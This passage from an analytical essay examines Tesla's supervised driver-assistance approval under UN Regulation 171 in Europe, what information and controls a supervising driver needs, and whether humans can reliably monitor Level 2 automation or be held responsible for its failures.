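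Speed was another problem because the European software could exceed the limit by up to 50%, while Regulation 171 does not let drivers set a default margin above it. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. For the alert driver with good brakes in the earlier fog example, the stopping distance falls from 62 to 40 metres, which gives a supervising driver considerably more room to correct a mistake.

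Tesla also gave up the old name, and RDW announced that "Tesla Assisted Driving" would appear on the display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Germany's transport ministry had criticised the old name as misleading, and that Italy is the twelfth European country to permit the system. EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. *EU-Abstimmung über Teslas autonomes Fahren wurde verschoben* (2026) reports that Sweden and some other member states have raised concerns about speeding. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

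According to RDW, manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and the authority checks them once they are on the road. After nine crashes, NHTSA was therefore asking Tesla how early its fog alerts appear, whereas a European manufacturer has to explain its warnings before approval. Advance approval does not guarantee that a design is adequate, since RDW approved the 50% speed margin and then approved a lower one seven months later. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so crash records from one region do not apply directly to the other.

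### What a supervising driver needs

The table combines the regulation's original text with the research and the two conditions of meaningful human control. No single source sets out the requirements this way.

| Requirement | The supervisor's question | Condition it serves | Evidence | Does Regulation 171 demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Which tasks are mine? | Tracing: understanding | Two of 20 drivers matched responsibility to mode, though most errors were cautious ones (Novakazi and colleagues) | Yes, but the system can count as "active" while she overrides it |
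| What the system has detected | Has it registered what I can see? | Tracking: she can make up for what it misses | Mixed: boxes raised drivers' own ratings of their awareness, with no clear effect on takeovers | Mostly no; it must show the speed limit it has identified |
| Next manoeuvre | What will it do if I do nothing? | Tracking: she can stop it in time | Some: in one experiment, showing the planned path improved responses to silent failures | Yes, if the car will leave its lane; not if it will drive straight on |
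| Approaching limit | Will it cope with the next stretch? | Tracking, and tracing if she learns from it | Drivers preferred advance notice at Level 3; late alerts preceded crashes in fog and glare | Yes, if the system detects the limit; no minimum time |
| Required action | What must I do now? | Tracking: she can respond | Reminders kept eyes on the road, but 28% of drivers still hit the obstacle | Yes, with maximum times |
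| Ease of override | Can I make it do something else? | Tracking: her reasons prevail | Drivers needed less force with shared steering | Yes: pedals, and at most 50 N at the wheel |
| Record of events | What happened, and could it happen again? | Tracing: others can answer for it, and she can learn | The car's data showed what it had detected at Key Largo | Partly: manufacturers report to authorities, not to drivers |

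The regulation's strongest requirements are those an inspector can check by timing something or measuring a force. It does least to ensure that drivers know what the car has detected and when it is going to continue straight, which they need to know to catch a silent failure. This gap is understandable, because there is also less evidence for displaying this information than one would want before making it compulsory. A larger experiment on silent failures, able to detect a halving of the crash rate, would do more to close the gap than redrafting the regulation.

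### When the requirements conflict

More information usually means more distraction. Carsten and Martens want a Level 2 display to show very little, yet the driver can't find the car's mistakes without knowing what the car has detected. Regulation 171 makes checking harder because it counts looking at the dashboard as looking away from the road, so a driver who studies the display for five seconds to check on the car is classed as inattentive. The best compromise is probably a windscreen display that shows only the car's path and the objects in it. Even then, a graphic could hide a pedestrian, so designers would have to test the display.

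Making the driver comfortable conflicts with keeping her attentive. Carsten and Martens want smooth, predictable driving, but also suggest that a car should slow down or even swerve within its lane when the driver lets go of the wheel. A car can do both if it becomes uncomfortable only when she stops supervising. Psychological comfort, which they describe partly as a feeling that the vehicle is in control, is harder to reconcile with attention. That feeling is fine in a Level 4 car but mistaken in a Level 2 car, where the interface should prevent it.

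Research and regulation also conflict over whether the driver should always be able to override the car. Regulation 171 lets the driver do so at any time, whereas Carsten and Martens would sometimes have the car ignore or limit a dangerous input. The experiment on swerving around a pedestrian supports their proposal for emergencies that the car handles reliably. But a car that has mistaken a shadow for a vehicle will classify the driver's input as dangerous with just as much confidence. Limiting the accelerator when the car is far above the speed limit, as in Katy, seems easier to defend than limiting the steering or the brakes, since a driver rarely needs to go that fast.

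Standard symbols would help people who switch between cars, but they could also preserve a mediocre design. Regulation 171 calls for a uniform standard on messages and controls but doesn't provide one. Software updates already change what owners have learned so often that giving up some novelty for a standard seems worthwhile.

### The case for changing the task instead

Bainbridge objects that people cannot do this monitoring, however good the display. Carsten and Martens quote her conclusion that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her remedy was to give the monitoring to an automatic alarm, which can't help a Level 2 driver with silent failures. If she is right, designers should change the task, whether by having the driver steer throughout, confining the system to roads where its mistakes are harmless, or building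 a car that needs no supervisor. The Dutch examiners who didn't want monitoring to become a key driving task had reached much the same view.

Carsten and Martens accept most of the objection, but reply that a driver who only monitors is very different from one who is still coupled to the car through an active control. They conclude that Level 2 systems should keep the driver's hands on the wheel almost continuously. On the test track, however, several drivers hit the obstacle with their hands on the wheel. A sensor can register a hand resting on the wheel even if the driver isn't steering. The reply is much stronger if the driver is actually steering, as with haptic shared control, but then she is no longer only monitoring, which largely concedes Bainbridge's point.

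A defender of supervision could argue that it doesn't have to be reliable as long as the car rarely fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car fails silently 10 times in 100,000 kilometres, its driver misses 5% of the failures, and every missed failure causes a crash. The expected number of crashes is 0.5. A better version fails only once in the same distance, but its driver has grown complacent and misses 28% of failures, as on the test track. The expected number falls to 0.28, even though the supervision is much worse. The improvement would disappear only if the driver missed at least half of the failures.

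This is a good argument about safety, and it may well justify allowing such cars, but it does not justify holding the driver responsible. In the second car she would miss more than a quarter of the failures even if she behaved like a typical attentive driver, and the law would still treat each crash as one she should have prevented. Anyone who accepts the argument should also accept that the manufacturer, which benefits from the car's better record, should be held responsible for more of the remaining crashes.

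Carsten and Martens come close to rejecting Level 2. They write that the most self-explanatory design would let a driver switch the system on only where it works properly and the driver can safely attend to something else for a while.
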